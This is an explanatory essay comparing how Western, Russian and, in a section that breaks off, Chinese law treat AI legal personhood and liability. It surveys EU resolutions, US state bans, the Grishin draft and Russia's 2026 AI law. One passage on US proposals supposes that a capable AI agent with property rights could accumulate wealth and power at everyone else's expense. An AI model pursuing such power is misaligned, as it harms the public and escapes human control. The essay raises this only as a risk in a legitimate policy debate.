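# How Legal Traditions Outside the West Approach AI Personhood and Rights

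## What is a legal person, and what have Europe and the United States decided about AI?

Legal personality is the ability to hold rights and duties in law. Every human being has it, and so do companies, universities and states, but AI systems do not. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that wherever legislatures and courts have ruled on AI's status, they have classed it as a thing that persons own and use.

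Western academics have long debated whether that should change, and parliaments took up the question fairly recently. Judges, lawmakers and scholars in Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, India, the Islamic world and Africa have also considered it, sometimes with the same concepts and sometimes with quite different ones. The answer affects who pays when an autonomous machine injures someone, whether software could own the money it earns, and whether anybody could go to court on a machine's behalf.

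### Subjects, objects and some awkward cases

Lawyers divide the world into legal subjects and legal objects. A legal subject, or legal person, is anything that can hold rights and duties. A legal object is anything that subjects have rights over, such as land, a car or software. Alexander and colleagues trace this division to Roman law and the early common law, and find it today in the United States, Canada and Europe. Lawyers further divide legal subjects into natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, which are all other legal subjects.

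A company is the standard example of a juridical person. It owns its factory, while the shareholders own only their shares. It can borrow money, sue a customer and go bankrupt, and its creditors generally cannot take the shareholders' houses to cover its debts. Humans sign contracts on its behalf.

An infant is a natural person and can inherit a house, but only a guardian can sell it for them. The infant lacks legal capacity, the power to acquire rights and duties by one's own acts. Software is in roughly the opposite position. An AI agent can negotiate a price and place an order, which an infant cannot, but it has no rights or duties of its own for the order to affect. Chesterman (2026) points out in *From Slaves to Synths?* that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model law, and similar frameworks make contracts concluded by electronic agents valid without making the agents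 persons. If the algorithm errs, the law attributes the error to whoever was using it.

Animals are legally objects. Cruelty laws protect a dog from suffering, but it cannot own anything, and if it bites someone, its owner is the one held responsible. Animal rights groups have tried to change this status and have mostly failed. In Colorado, one group filed a claim on behalf of five zoo elephants using habeas corpus, the procedure by which a person in custody challenges the detention. The state's Supreme Court ruled 6–0 that an elephant is not a person and so cannot bring such a claim, the ABA Journal reported. New York courts gave a fuller reason in litigation over two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, holding that rights presuppose duties and that a chimpanzee cannot bear any. Chesterman notes that critics of that ruling could easily reply that infants and comatose patients are persons even though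 they bear no duties either.

Lawyers disagree about whether personality comes in degrees. A New York judge in another chimpanzee case called the choice between person and thing "all-or-nothing". Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes two academic theories of legal personality. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties, so a legislature could make almost anything a legal person. The bundle theory, which Liebman takes from the legal philosopher Visa Kurki, treats personality as a cluster of separate "incidents", such as having fundamental rights or being liable for harm, so it is natural to ask which incidents, if any, an AI should have. Legal practice seems to fit the bundle theory, at least for juridical persons, since a company can own land but cannot marry.

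### Two reasons for making something a person

Chesterman sorts the reasons for granting legal personality into two groups. Instrumental reasons are about convenience. Legislatures make companies legal persons, for example, because commerce works better when a single entity holds the debts and contracts. Inherent reasons are about moral worth. Some beings, including humans, have a claim to rights for their own sake, and the law ought to acknowledge it. Alexander and colleagues make a closely related distinction: law constitutes persons such as companies but only recognizes human beings, who exist whatever a legislature does.

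The reasons require different evidence. Someone who wants AI systems to carry their own liability has to show that victims would be compensated and that designers would stay careful. The systems wouldn't have to be conscious, just as companies don't. Someone who thinks an AI has a claim to rights has to show that it has moral status, meaning that its interests count for their own sake, whatever the law says. The resulting rights would also be quite different. A machine whose legal role is to pay damages needs a bank account and an address for lawsuits, while a machine with interests of its own might need protection from mistreatment and, like an infant, might have no duties.

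Chesterman thinks that neither kind of reason is strong enough today. The instrumental case relies on a poor analogy with companies. A company is a group of people acting together, so its decisions can be traced to them, while an AI system is an artefact whose behaviour even its makers may not understand. If a legislature made a self-driving car a separate legal person, the manufacturer could say after a crash that the car was liable, even though the car would own nothing to pay damages with.

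If a self-driving car were a legal person, someone else could fund it to cover the harm it causes. Some scholars have proposed using the *peculium* for AI, a mechanism of Roman law that let a slave do business for a master without having legal personality. But once the law can require a manufacturer to put up money, it is hard to see what making the car a legal person adds. Chesterman would rather require financial security for potential harms directly, along with traceable code and strict duties of oversight.

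Chesterman argues that the inherent case fails because machines simulate responses and do not suffer. People readily attribute emotions to anything with eyes, a voice or a name, so their reactions to a machine are evidence about people, not about the machine. Chesterman concludes that most legal systems could confer personality on AI, that none must, and that all should refrain for now. A legislature that can make a company a legal person can do the same for a chatbot, so the dispute is about whether doing so would be wise or just.

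### Europe drops the electronic person

"The West" is a rough label for debates in the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose participants mostly read one another. Even Chesterman, whose sources are largely English and American, teaches in Singapore. These places differ in both their positions and their legal methods. American judges can develop the law of persons case by case, while most of continental Europe works from codes. New Zealand has made a river a legal person, but Utah has forbidden its courts to do the same for any body of water. Nor do these places form a separate family of legal systems, since Russian, Japanese and Chinese civil law also draw on European codes.

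The most famous of these proposals is in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017 that asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, for new legislation. Parliament wanted the Commission to consider a specific legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause, and perhaps also able to make decisions and deal with third parties in their own right.

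The proposal came last in a list of options that included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It was made for practical reasons and did not suggest that robots had a moral claim to anything. The resolution was a request to the Commission, which alone could turn it into a legislative proposal and never did so.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter to the Commission against the idea. They thought that Parliament had overrated what robots could do, partly under the influence of science fiction and sensational press reports. They argued that a robot with a status modelled on that of natural persons would acquire human rights, such as rights to dignity and citizenship, which would conflict with the rights of actual humans. If the model were instead a company, the robot would need human beings behind it to represent and direct it. This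 second argument seems less decisive, because a legislature could require a human representative for a robot, much as infants have guardians. But relying on a human representative would remove most of the reason for making the robot a separate debtor.

By October 2020 the European Parliament had changed its position. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) states that AI systems do not need legal personality, because the harm they do can nearly always be traced to someone who built, deployed or interfered with them. The vote was 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary. Members asked instead for rules on claims against the operators of AI systems and for a revision of product liability law. A resolution on intellectual property from the same day also opposed personality for AI, as Lexgo's *European Parliament proposal for a future oriented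 civil liability framework* noted. Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) criticized the refusal in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, framing the issue as a choice between writing new law and patching existing tools.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as an object, as earlier law did. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and places duties on the people and organizations that develop them ("providers") or use them ("deployers"). It gives AI systems themselves no rights or duties.

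The revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, deals with compensation. The 1985 version already made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, meaning they had to pay for harm even if they were not at fault. The new version counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats its developer as a manufacturer. In deciding whether a product was defective, courts must consider, among other things, its ability to keep learning after it reaches the market. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

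The directive leaves some gaps. It compensates human beings for injury and for certain losses of property and data, but it does not cover a company's trading losses or harm done by a system that was not defective. In 2022 the Commission proposed a second directive to make fault-based claims easier to bring in AI cases, then withdrew it in 2025. Fault liability, which makes people pay for harm only if they caused it carelessly or on purpose, therefore remains largely a matter for each member state. The electronic person was supposed to fill gaps of this sort, but EU lawmakers seem to have judged them tolerable.

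### The United States: professors and state legislatures

American scholars took up the question early. In 1992 the law professor Lawrence Solum published "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences" ("personhood" is the usual American word for legal personality). Solum examined whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing money for someone else, and whether it could claim constitutional rights for itself. These two cases closely match Chesterman's two kinds of reason.

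One concern about an AI serving as a trustee was that it could not answer for a breach of trust, and Solum considered insurance as a remedy. On constitutional rights, Solum examined the claims that a machine must lack something essential, such as a soul, consciousness or free will. Solum concluded that there would be good reason to treat an AI as a person if it behaved in the right way and cognitive science confirmed that the processes behind its behaviour resembled those of a human mind.

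Later writers have strengthened the instrumental case. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that letting advanced AI systems hold property and make contracts could be useful, since the law could then hold the systems themselves to account. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), an AI Frontiers commentary that cites them, explains how this might work. An agent with goals needs money or computing power to pursue them, and a court could take these away, so the agent has a reason to obey the law whether or not it is conscious. This partly answers Chesterman's objection about the penniless car, because the agent would have assets to lose and the penalty would be meant to influence its future conduct as well as pay the victim.

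But the argument holds only if legal penalties would change what such a system does, and the commentary accepts that much more empirical work is needed to establish this. There is also a danger that a capable agent with the right to own property and control companies could use it to accumulate wealth and power at everyone else's expense. And if AI systems could vote, their votes would be easy to multiply because software is easy to copy.

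State legislatures have mostly considered proposals to deny AI legal personhood. AI Frontiers counts such bills in 12 states since 2022. Four became law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The commentary describes all four as bans, but their texts differ more than that description suggests.

Idaho's law came first, and AI was not the main reason for it. According to Liebman, the sponsor, Representative Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2022) denies personhood to environmental elements, AI, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. It also preserves the status of companies and other bodies that Idaho recognized before July 2022.

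The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) goes further. It forbids any "governmental entity", including the courts and the legislature itself, to grant legal personhood to AI or recognize it in AI. The ban also covers ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects. The statute defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual, or of a person other than an individual, so the ban covers the legal status of a company as well as that of a human being. The wording is less clear about whether it also covers a very limited status, such as the mere ability to hold an insurance fund. The legislature can remove the restriction on itself by repealing it.

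North Dakota and Tennessee have weaker laws. North Dakota's 2023 bill began as a prohibition so broad that its list of non-persons included corporations. Liebman reports that legislators removed the prohibition and passed a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's code. Tennessee's bill began with definitions of "life" and "human being" that extended to embryos. LegiList's *SB 837* records a Senate amendment that reduced the bill to a single provision that the word "person" in the Tennessee Code does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or machines. The bill became law on 28 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation. Such definitions determine how courts read existing statutes, but they do not prevent a later statute from creating a special status for AI.

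The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, a bill that illustrates the direction of newer proposals, would declare AI systems "nonsentient" for all purposes of state law and deny them any form of personhood. An AI could not marry, own property or serve as a company director. The owner or user who employed an AI system would be responsible for harm it caused, developers and manufacturers would be liable for defects, and calling a system "aligned" would not by itself excuse anyone. The bill had three committee hearings in October and November 2025, at which the industry group TechNet opposed it. As of August 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives' *Technology and Innovation* page listed no vote on the bill.

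Oklahoma's House passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action after 21 April. The sponsor has since talked about reintroducing some of these AI proposals in new versions, according to High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order for states* (2026).

Sponsors give two sorts of reason, one religious and the other about accountability. Ohio's Thaddeus Claggett has appealed to the doctrine that only humans bear God's image. On accountability, Ohio Capital Journal's *What’s in Ohio’s proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) describes the aim as ending "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence. Chesterman has the same reasonable worry about the self-driving car, but the rules on owners and manufacturers address it. Declaring AI nonsentient adds nothing, since the law holds owners liable for harm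 done by their dogs even though dogs are sentient.

In the short run these laws change little, because AI systems had no rights to lose. According to AI Frontiers, their main effect is to stop judges from recognizing AI personality on their own initiative. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights organization, sued over Utah's law in January 2025, arguing that the legislature cannot dictate legal conclusions to the courts. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to Tony Rost's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Liebman criticizes Utah's law as incoherent. Its sponsor said of the bill, "It identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it", but companies in Utah are still legal persons.

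The state laws also bear on a debate about whether AI systems might have a claim to rights because of their own welfare. AI Frontiers names Jeff Sebo and Robert Long among the experts who believe that AI systems might be conscious or become so. If they might be, the argument goes, treating them purely as property risks neglecting or abusing beings whose interests count, and the law should leave room for welfare protections or even fundamental rights. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 percent chance of AI with some kind of "inner experience" within ten years. Anthropic describes the moral status of its own model, Claude, as "deeply uncertain". None of this is strong evidence about the machines themselves. Rost grants that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, and that companies could use claims about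 AI's moral status to resist regulation. Rost's proposal, which does not depend on strong evidence, is that a ban should expire after, say, ten years unless the legislature renews it, or should go back for review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. Rost says none of the state laws or pending bills contains either provision.

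## How do Russian jurists and lawmakers treat AI's legal status?

Russian law treats AI systems as legal objects, as European and US law do. Filipova and Koroteev (2023), in *Future of the Artificial Intelligence*, explain that it regards a robot as a thing and an AI system without a body as intellectual property, so either one belongs to somebody. The type of intellectual property is less clear, because the statutory definition of AI covers infrastructure and services as well as software.

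Russian lawyers have argued for a decade about whether this should change. Two have set out, article by article, how a robot could become a legal person. Others have replied that the idea is absurd, or possible but pointless. When parliament passed its first general law on AI in July 2026, it did not take up the proposal.

### The Grishin draft

In December 2016 the law firm Dentons drafted a law on robots, known as the "Grishin law", for the venture capital firm Grishin Robotics. Arkhipov and Naumov (2017), who wrote the draft, published it in full in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Devices in Legal Context* and explained that they wanted to start a discussion, not to give parliament a finished bill. According to The Lawyer Mag's *Global giant ponders role of Russian robots*, the draft went to scientific and academic institutions for comment. In February 2017 the European Parliament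 asked the Commission to consider electronic persons, but the Grishin draft described in much more detail how such a person would work.

The draft would have added a chapter on "robot-agents" to the Civil Code. An ordinary robot would remain property. For a robot to become a robot-agent, its manufacturer would voluntarily enter the model in a state register, and its owner would then declare publicly that the robot had started operating as one. From that moment, the robot could acquire rights and duties in its own name and would have separate property from which to meet its obligations. Before then, the law would attribute its actions to whoever owned, rented or otherwise lawfully used it.

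The draft limits the liability of a robot-agent's owner or holder to the property they have handed over to the robot. If a factory gives a robot a million roubles to buy spare parts and the robot orders more than it can pay for, the supplier could claim the million roubles but none of the factory's other property. This limit may not apply if the robot injures a visitor. The draft counts a robot as dangerous property if people cannot fully control it and it is therefore more likely to cause harm, and the holder of dangerous property is strictly liable for the harm. In both cases, the owner or holder could avoid liability by proving that the cause lay with the developer, manufacturer or maintenance company. That party would then normally be liable regardless of fault.

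The robot's legal personality would be narrow. The government would decide which kinds of business robot-agents could do. Each robot would need an emergency function for reporting a legal dispute it could not resolve, and dealings with it would then stop until its human or corporate owner or holder stepped in. Only the owner could represent it in court. The holder would normally run the robot by changing its software settings, and the rules on a company's highest governing body would apply by analogy. Arkhipov and Naumov relied on the theory that a juridical person is a fiction created by the legal order, so it need not resemble a human being. They conceded that robots' legal personality was probably not yet an urgent practical question.

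The draft has some weak points. Under one article, a robot-agent has its own property, but under another, that property belongs to the owner and the robot only possesses or uses it. The difference would matter if the owner went bankrupt, because it could determine whether creditors could seize the robot's funds. The draft also allows one robot-agent to be the holder of another and makes the holder liable for harm the other does. A company could apparently protect its own money from victims' claims by putting a nearly penniless robot in charge of a dangerous one. This would create the problem Chesterman worries about with a self-driving car that owns nothing.

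### Sukhanov's argument from property

In *A Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Law Issues of Digitalization*, Sukhanov (2026) of Moscow State University calls attempts to declare AI a subject of civil law absurd. Sukhanov thinks the name misleads laypeople, who hear "intelligence" and overlook "artificial", although AI is a type of computer program.

Sukhanov argues that an AI system cannot in principle be a subject of civil law because it has no property. Many writers assume that an AI with a will and consciousness would have to be a legal subject, but Sukhanov thinks property is what matters in civil law. People who take part in commerce make contracts and do other things with legal consequences. They have to answer for the results by paying, so each of them needs property of their own. Sukhanov thinks this rule also holds for companies, even though they exist only on paper,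 because a company's founders set aside property to answer for its debts, which as a rule protects their own. Sukhanov suspects that developers and operators are behind the proposals to make AI a legal subject because they want to shift their own liability onto the machine.

Sukhanov's conclusion is too strong. AI systems own nothing, but neither does a company until somebody puts property into it. A statute could require the owner of an AI system to give it money before it became a person, and the Grishin draft at least tried to provide for separate property. Sukhanov's argument, like Chesterman's, does count against giving legal personality to an AI system that has no assets.

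The suspicion about motives is harder to answer. Anisimov (2026) shares it in *Legal personality of robots*, warning that corporations could use electronic personality to escape liability, but adding that this may change in future. But companies also shield their founders from liability, which Sukhanov himself describes as half of their purpose. Opponents of robot-agents therefore need to explain why limited liability is acceptable for a company but not for a robot.

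Uvarkin (2026) argues in *The Autonomy of the Person and the Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that an AI "subject" could be punished or made to compensate only in money. A statute would therefore have to give it property separate from that of the company that develops or operates it. Lawyers can already separate property by creating a company. For example, a firm that wants to contain the risks of its delivery robots can put them in a subsidiary. Uvarkin argues that nobody has shown that companies do this job badly, so a second legal fiction would only give the people who really caused the harm a way to avoid paying for it.

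Uvarkin makes a better objection than Sukhanov by accepting that a statute could give an AI assets and asking what the benefit would be. But the objection doesn't address Salib and Goldstein's argument, from the American debate, that an AI with something to lose might itself have a reason to obey the law. A subsidiary's assets give its managers, but not the software, an incentive to be careful. Uvarkin would presumably reply that software has no aims that a penalty could frustrate.

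### Uvarkin's argument from will

Uvarkin, who runs a Moscow law firm, accepts that AI systems produce the same results as human thinking on many tasks and already exceed humans in computing and analysis, but denies that this bears on their legal status. A legal subject is someone who forms intentions and is free to act on them, and much of the law makes sense only on that assumption. Criminal courts, for example, ask whether a defendant acted deliberately or under duress to determine how far the act was the defendant's own.

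AI systems are autonomous only in the sense that they can work for long periods without outside control on a task somebody else has set. Uvarkin gives the example of two Facebook chatbots that learned to negotiate with each other in 2017 and invented their own language. They improved their tactics and their means of communication, but they did not decide to negotiate. Uvarkin says a refusal to negotiate could have been a sign of autonomy. Stock-trading robots can also buy and sell by themselves, but they follow a strategy that somebody built into them, and a person can switch them off.

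Uvarkin cites Valery Zorkin, the chairman of Russia's Constitutional Court, for support. Zorkin told the St Petersburg International Legal Forum in 2024 that legal doctrine had always connected the concept of a legal subject with will and interest, and that one could not speak of AI as a subject without them. This was a remark in a speech, not a ruling, and it leaves open what should happen if an AI did have a will and interests. Uvarkin presents another jurist, Sarbash, as echoing Zorkin, but Sarbash goes further, saying that civil law will have a new subject if robots come to have free will and interests of their own.

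Refusing a task is a poor test of autonomy. Chatbots now often refuse requests, and few people would take this as evidence of free will, since developers train them to refuse. But if every refusal counts as following instructions, it is hard to see what behaviour could show that an AI had aims of its own. The same reasoning would cast doubt on human autonomy, since people's aims depend partly on their genes and upbringing. Uvarkin considers a version of this problem from the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who thinks that free will is an illusion. He answers that biology and outside circumstances may explain simple behaviour but obviously cannot explain creative impulses or self-sacrifice, which Sapolsky would probably dispute.

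A further difficulty is that the law does not require every subject to have a working will. Rybin (2025) points out in *Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligence* that an adult whom a court has declared legally incapable depends entirely on a guardian but is still a legal subject. This seems to be because the law protects all humans, in which case the adult's status comes from being human and not from having an autonomous will.

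Companies are the other obvious counterexample. Uvarkin answers that a company does have a will, in a derivative sense. Under Article 53 of the Civil Code, it acts through its governing bodies, and their decisions trace back to human beings, however complicated the structure. Companies therefore don't support granting legal personhood to things that have no humans inside them.

But a robot-agent could also have humans behind it. Under the Grishin draft, its holder would run it much as a governing body runs a company. The difference is that people make a company's decisions, whereas the holder would only adjust the settings of a program that makes its own choices. This difference matters less the more closely the holder controls the robot. For example, a robot that buys parts from an approved list at approved prices carries out its owner's will about as faithfully as a junior employee does.

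Uvarkin argues that legal status depends on social purposes and values as well as will. Uvarkin accepts that an AI with its own will and interests is possible in theory, but argues that it would not serve the needs of human society. On this view, even a machine that passed the test of will would have no claim to personality. Uvarkin and Sarbash therefore disagree about the purpose of a legal order, namely whether it should acknowledge any being with a will or create only the persons that humans find useful.

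### Could parliament do it anyway?

Dremliuga, Mamychev and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence as a subject of law*, see fewer obstacles to legal personality for AI. They observe that opponents usually name something essential that machines lack, although there is no agreed list of qualities that a legal subject must have. Legal systems have recognized idols and geographical features as well as companies. Nothing in the concept of a legal subject would stop a state from adding AI systems, and company law would provide a model.

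Dremliuga and colleagues distinguish whether a legislature can grant AI legal personality from whether it should. They think the arguments on both sides of the second question are often moral, and that people have no moral duty to recognize today's AI systems as legal persons because these systems have too little in common with human beings. They add that this could change. Their position is close to Chesterman's view that legislatures can confer personality on AI but need not. It weakens Sukhanov's claim that doing so is impossible, but gives legislatures no reason to do it.

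Other Russian scholars have questioned whether will is relevant at all. *AI through the Prism of Its Legal Personality* (Yapryntsev, Khmelevskoi and Kalashnikov, 2025) reports Kibalnik and Volosyuk's view that claims about the presence or absence of "will" rest on metaphysics and ideology, while decisions about legal status are mainly about the public interest. *Deconstruction of the Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligence* (Stepanov, 2021) traces the connection between will and legal personality to nineteenth-century German jurists, some of whom defined a right as a sphere in which the holder's will prevails. Under that definition, only humans could have rights, except by a legal fiction. Later theorists abandoned it, which allowed them to describe animals and AI systems as holders of rights, although Stepanov also finds faults in these more flexible theories.

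Those who want a new status disagree about its form. Rybin describes two main groups. One would adapt the rules on companies. Ladenkov, for example, argues that an AI system, like a company, has no physical existence and serves people's economic interests, and that the state could register both in a similar way. The other group, which Rybin says is more popular, would create a separate "electronic person" or "electronic agent". Morkhat and Tyutcheva use the term "electronic person", as does the European Parliament.

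Filipova and Koroteev suggest a compromise. They think full personality would be a mistake, but that treating every AI system like any other object makes less sense as the systems improve. They would add AI systems to the Civil Code's list of objects and classify some of them, based on what they do, as "electronic agents". An electronic agent would be a "quasi-subject", able to perform certain acts with legal effect. It could be a robot or a purely virtual system. The Grishin draft, by contrast, excluded programs that were not part of a separate physical device, so an AI system that negotiated contracts from a server could not have become a robot-agent.

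### Rybin's Roman slave

Rybin gives the most detailed account of what a quasi-subject might be. (The article's English abstract has "quasi-object", but the Russian text consistently has "quasi-subject".) Rybin starts from Russia's national AI strategy, which defines AI as a set of technological solutions that imitates human cognitive functions and achieves results at least comparable with those of human intellectual work. Rybin says the first half of this definition describes an object, while the second half attributes to AI something that lawyers normally look for in a subject.

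In 1918 the Russian jurist Durdenevsky proposed the term "abridged subject" for in-between cases: young children, people with severe mental illness, animals, embryos and Roman slaves. Rybin thinks the slave is the best model for AI, because the rules for children and incapable adults are meant to protect human beings.

Rybin suggests that AI systems could be property and still bring about legal results for the benefit of their owners or users, as slaves did in Roman law. Roman law treated a slave as a thing that an owner could buy and sell, but owners also wanted slaves to run farms, shops and ships for them, so jurists found ways to allow this. One was the *peculium*, a fund with which a slave could do business for a master. The slave's own debts were "natural obligations", which meant that a creditor could not sue the slave for payment, but nobody could demand the money back once the slave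 had paid. The creditor could instead sue the master, who was liable up to the value of the *peculium*.

The Grishin draft's cap on the owner's liability for contracts works in much the same way, although Arkhipov and Naumov modelled their robot-agent on the company. Unlike a company, which owns its property, a Roman slave managed property that belonged to the master, so calling an AI a quasi-subject on the Roman model would give it fewer rights than the name suggests, and perhaps none.

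Rybin discusses Klaus Heine's objections that slaves were real persons, able to think and feel, and that they could do far more than an AI system can do on its own. Rybin answers that AI may lack emotional intelligence but resembles human thinking in other ways, and that some systems far surpass ordinary human skills. This addresses the objection about abilities but not the one about personhood. Roman owners could trust a slave with a ship because the slave understood what a debt was and feared punishment. It's an open question whether software has anything equivalent.

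The other objection is that giving an AI the status of a slave would be morally wrong if it really is a rational being. Rybin replies that treating machines as our equals would lead to proceedings as absurd as the medieval trials of animals, in which defence counsel might argue that the court had not properly summoned the accused pigs or bees. That may be a fair reply about present systems. But Rybin also says that if "strong" AI, which does more than imitate human thought, ever appeared, lawyers would have to rethink the concepts of legal subject and liability altogether, so the model is meant only for machines without minds.

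The hardest problem for Rybin is who pays when the "digital slave" injures someone. Rybin would rather hold the manufacturer liable than the user, since manufacturers largely control the technology and can take precautions earlier. But the word "manufacturer" covers programmers, suppliers of data and algorithms, and other specialists, and it would be unfair to hold all of them responsible for one person's mistake. AI systems are also hard to predict, even for their developers. Rybin concludes that people should be liable only if they knew, or should have known, what might happen. This is close to ordinary fault liability, and a court could apply it without calling the machine a quasi-subject. The Russian government proposed a similar rule the following year.

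### Fault or danger: the draft of March 2026

On 18 March 2026 Russia's Ministry of Digital Development published a draft law on state regulation of AI. Pashchenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Bill*, calls it the first officially published bill on regulating AI from a federal executive body. Its declared aims were to speed up the development and use of AI, to keep people, society and the state safe, and to make Russia technologically independent. Pashchenko criticizes it for leaving the most important matters, including risk criteria and safety requirements, to later regulations.

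The draft did not make AI a legal subject. Sukhanov calls this almost its only merit, but thinks the copyright rules reintroduced the idea. Article 13 would have protected works "created by an automated system", which could be read as indirectly giving AI some intellectual property rights.

Sukhanov mainly criticized Article 11, on liability. It made developers, users and others responsible for the results of using AI, each in proportion to their fault. A model's developer, a system's operator or an AI service's owner would be liable for a harmful result only if they knew or should have known that it could happen. They would not be liable if they had taken exhaustive measures to prevent it and had complied with the law.

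Sukhanov wants the law to treat AI as a "source of increased danger" instead. Article 1079 of the Civil Code uses this category for hazardous things and activities, such as the use of vehicles, and makes whoever lawfully holds the dangerous thing strictly liable. In 2010 the Supreme Court explained that an activity belongs in this category if it is more likely to cause harm because people cannot fully control it. Sukhanov argues that AI fits this description, and points out that the draft law itself directed people to consider the likelihood that AI would damage life, health, reputation and property.

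Suppose a delivery robot hits a pedestrian because its software failed in unusual light, and no reasonable test would have revealed the defect. Under Article 11, the developer and the operator could both show that they had done everything possible, and the pedestrian might get nothing from either. Under Article 1079, the robot's holder would have to pay.

The two approaches also differ when several people are to blame. Article 1080 of the Civil Code makes people who cause harm together jointly liable, so the victim can claim the whole sum from any one of them, and they then settle the shares among themselves. If liability were proportional to fault, the victim would have to establish each party's share and would lose part of the compensation if one of them could not pay. Sukhanov thinks developers' wish to avoid liability for accidents is understandable but cannot be justified.

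Sukhanov seems to be right about the delivery robot. The company that profits from an unpredictable machine can bear the cost of accidents, or insure against them, more easily than the pedestrian can. If the holder always has to pay, there is no gap in liability for an electronic person to fill. Arkhipov and Naumov, who disagree with Sukhanov about legal personality, also wanted Article 1079 to cover dangerous robots, and their draft used nearly the same words as the Supreme Court.

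But they applied the category only to robots whose design or software made them dangerous, while Sukhanov extends it to AI technologies in general. The broader use is harder to defend. A program that recommends films is difficult to predict but unlikely to hurt anyone. A chatbot that gives bad financial advice can do a lot of damage, but nobody has to follow the advice, and it is odd to put the chatbot in the same category as a truck. The category would work better for AI if courts looked at what a system does and where it operates, as they would with other machines.

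### The law of July 2026

The Presidential Council for the Codification and Improvement of Civil Legislation, an expert body that reviews changes to the Civil Code, discussed the draft on 23 April 2026 and refused to support it. According to Sukhanov, the council based its opinion on the defects described in the article and added that the draft could not replace or change existing private-law rules in this area.

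On 8 July, the government's supporters in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed a much reduced version titled "On Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in the Russian Federation". Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the changes to the council's criticism and lists the provisions on liability and on copyright in works created by AI among those deleted. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported on 27 July that the president had signed the law. Its main provisions were due to take effect on 1 September 2026, and some others on 1 March 2027.

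The act has only 13 articles (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*). Its main rules concern "large foundational models", general-purpose AI models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Developers can seek "sovereign" or "national" status for a model, which brings state support. To qualify, they must be Russian companies, process users' requests in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and show that the model complies with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

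A sovereign model is a certified product whose developer receives the benefits, so the word "status" here does not refer to legal personality. The act comes closest to the question of personality where it defines a large foundational model as a computer program, or part of one, that provides information, makes decisions or predicts outcomes in accordance with objectives set by a human being. Computer programs are objects of copyright under the Civil Code, so the definition places the models among legal objects. The reference to human objectives also happens to match Uvarkin's view that AI systems pursue other people's aims.

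Neither Denuo nor Thotahewage and Tarasenko mention any Russian clause that, like Utah's law, expressly denies AI legal personality or forbids courts to recognize it. Russia's approach is closer to the European Union's AI Act, which also assumes that AI systems are objects. If the Russian parliament wanted to create a robot-agent, it would have to amend the Civil Code, but it would have no ban to repeal.

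Parliament also left open who pays for harm. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *State Duma Passes Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that rules on who is responsible for harm caused by robots will come later. The article joked, quoting Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, that a neural network was no longer a "trembling creature" and now "has the right", but it names no right that a network has acquired. The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, said the government would fill in the details by regulation to avoid losing time. Anton Nemkin, a member of the Duma's information technology committee, said legislators had deliberately kept the act short and that Russia must not lose the global technology race.

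Roman Mezentsev, an independent expert on banking technology, told the newspaper that the industry needed something more definite. If somebody loses money because a model invented a fact, it is unclear whether the user, the company that deployed the model, or its developer is liable. Mezentsev also wanted a right to human review of AI decisions, such as when a bank's software turns down a loan.

Parliament did half of what Sukhanov had proposed. It removed the fault rule by dropping Article 11, but it did not add AI to the list of sources of increased danger. The Civil Code therefore still applies, and the promised government regulations cannot simply override it because they rank below it. An injured pedestrian could already sue the operator of a delivery robot under Article 1079, and a court would have to decide whether the robot was a source of increased danger.

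## How do Chinese courts and regulators treat AI's legal status?

In December 2025 the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specializes in online disputes, explicitly ruled that a chatbot is not a legal subject and so cannot make a binding promise. Russian lawmakers, by contrast, only implied that AI is a legal object. The Hangzhou court based its ruling, in a claim for less than 10,000 yuan, on a list in the Civil Code. Nine months later, the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, assumed the same position in its first general guidance on AI disputes.

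### Three kinds of civil subject

The Civil Code calls legal subjects "civil subjects" and recognizes three kinds: natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organizations. "Legal person" is narrower in the Code than in English-language debates, covering companies, universities and other juridical persons but not human beings. An unincorporated organization, such as a partnership, can make contracts in its own name, but its investors must pay any debts that its own property can't cover.

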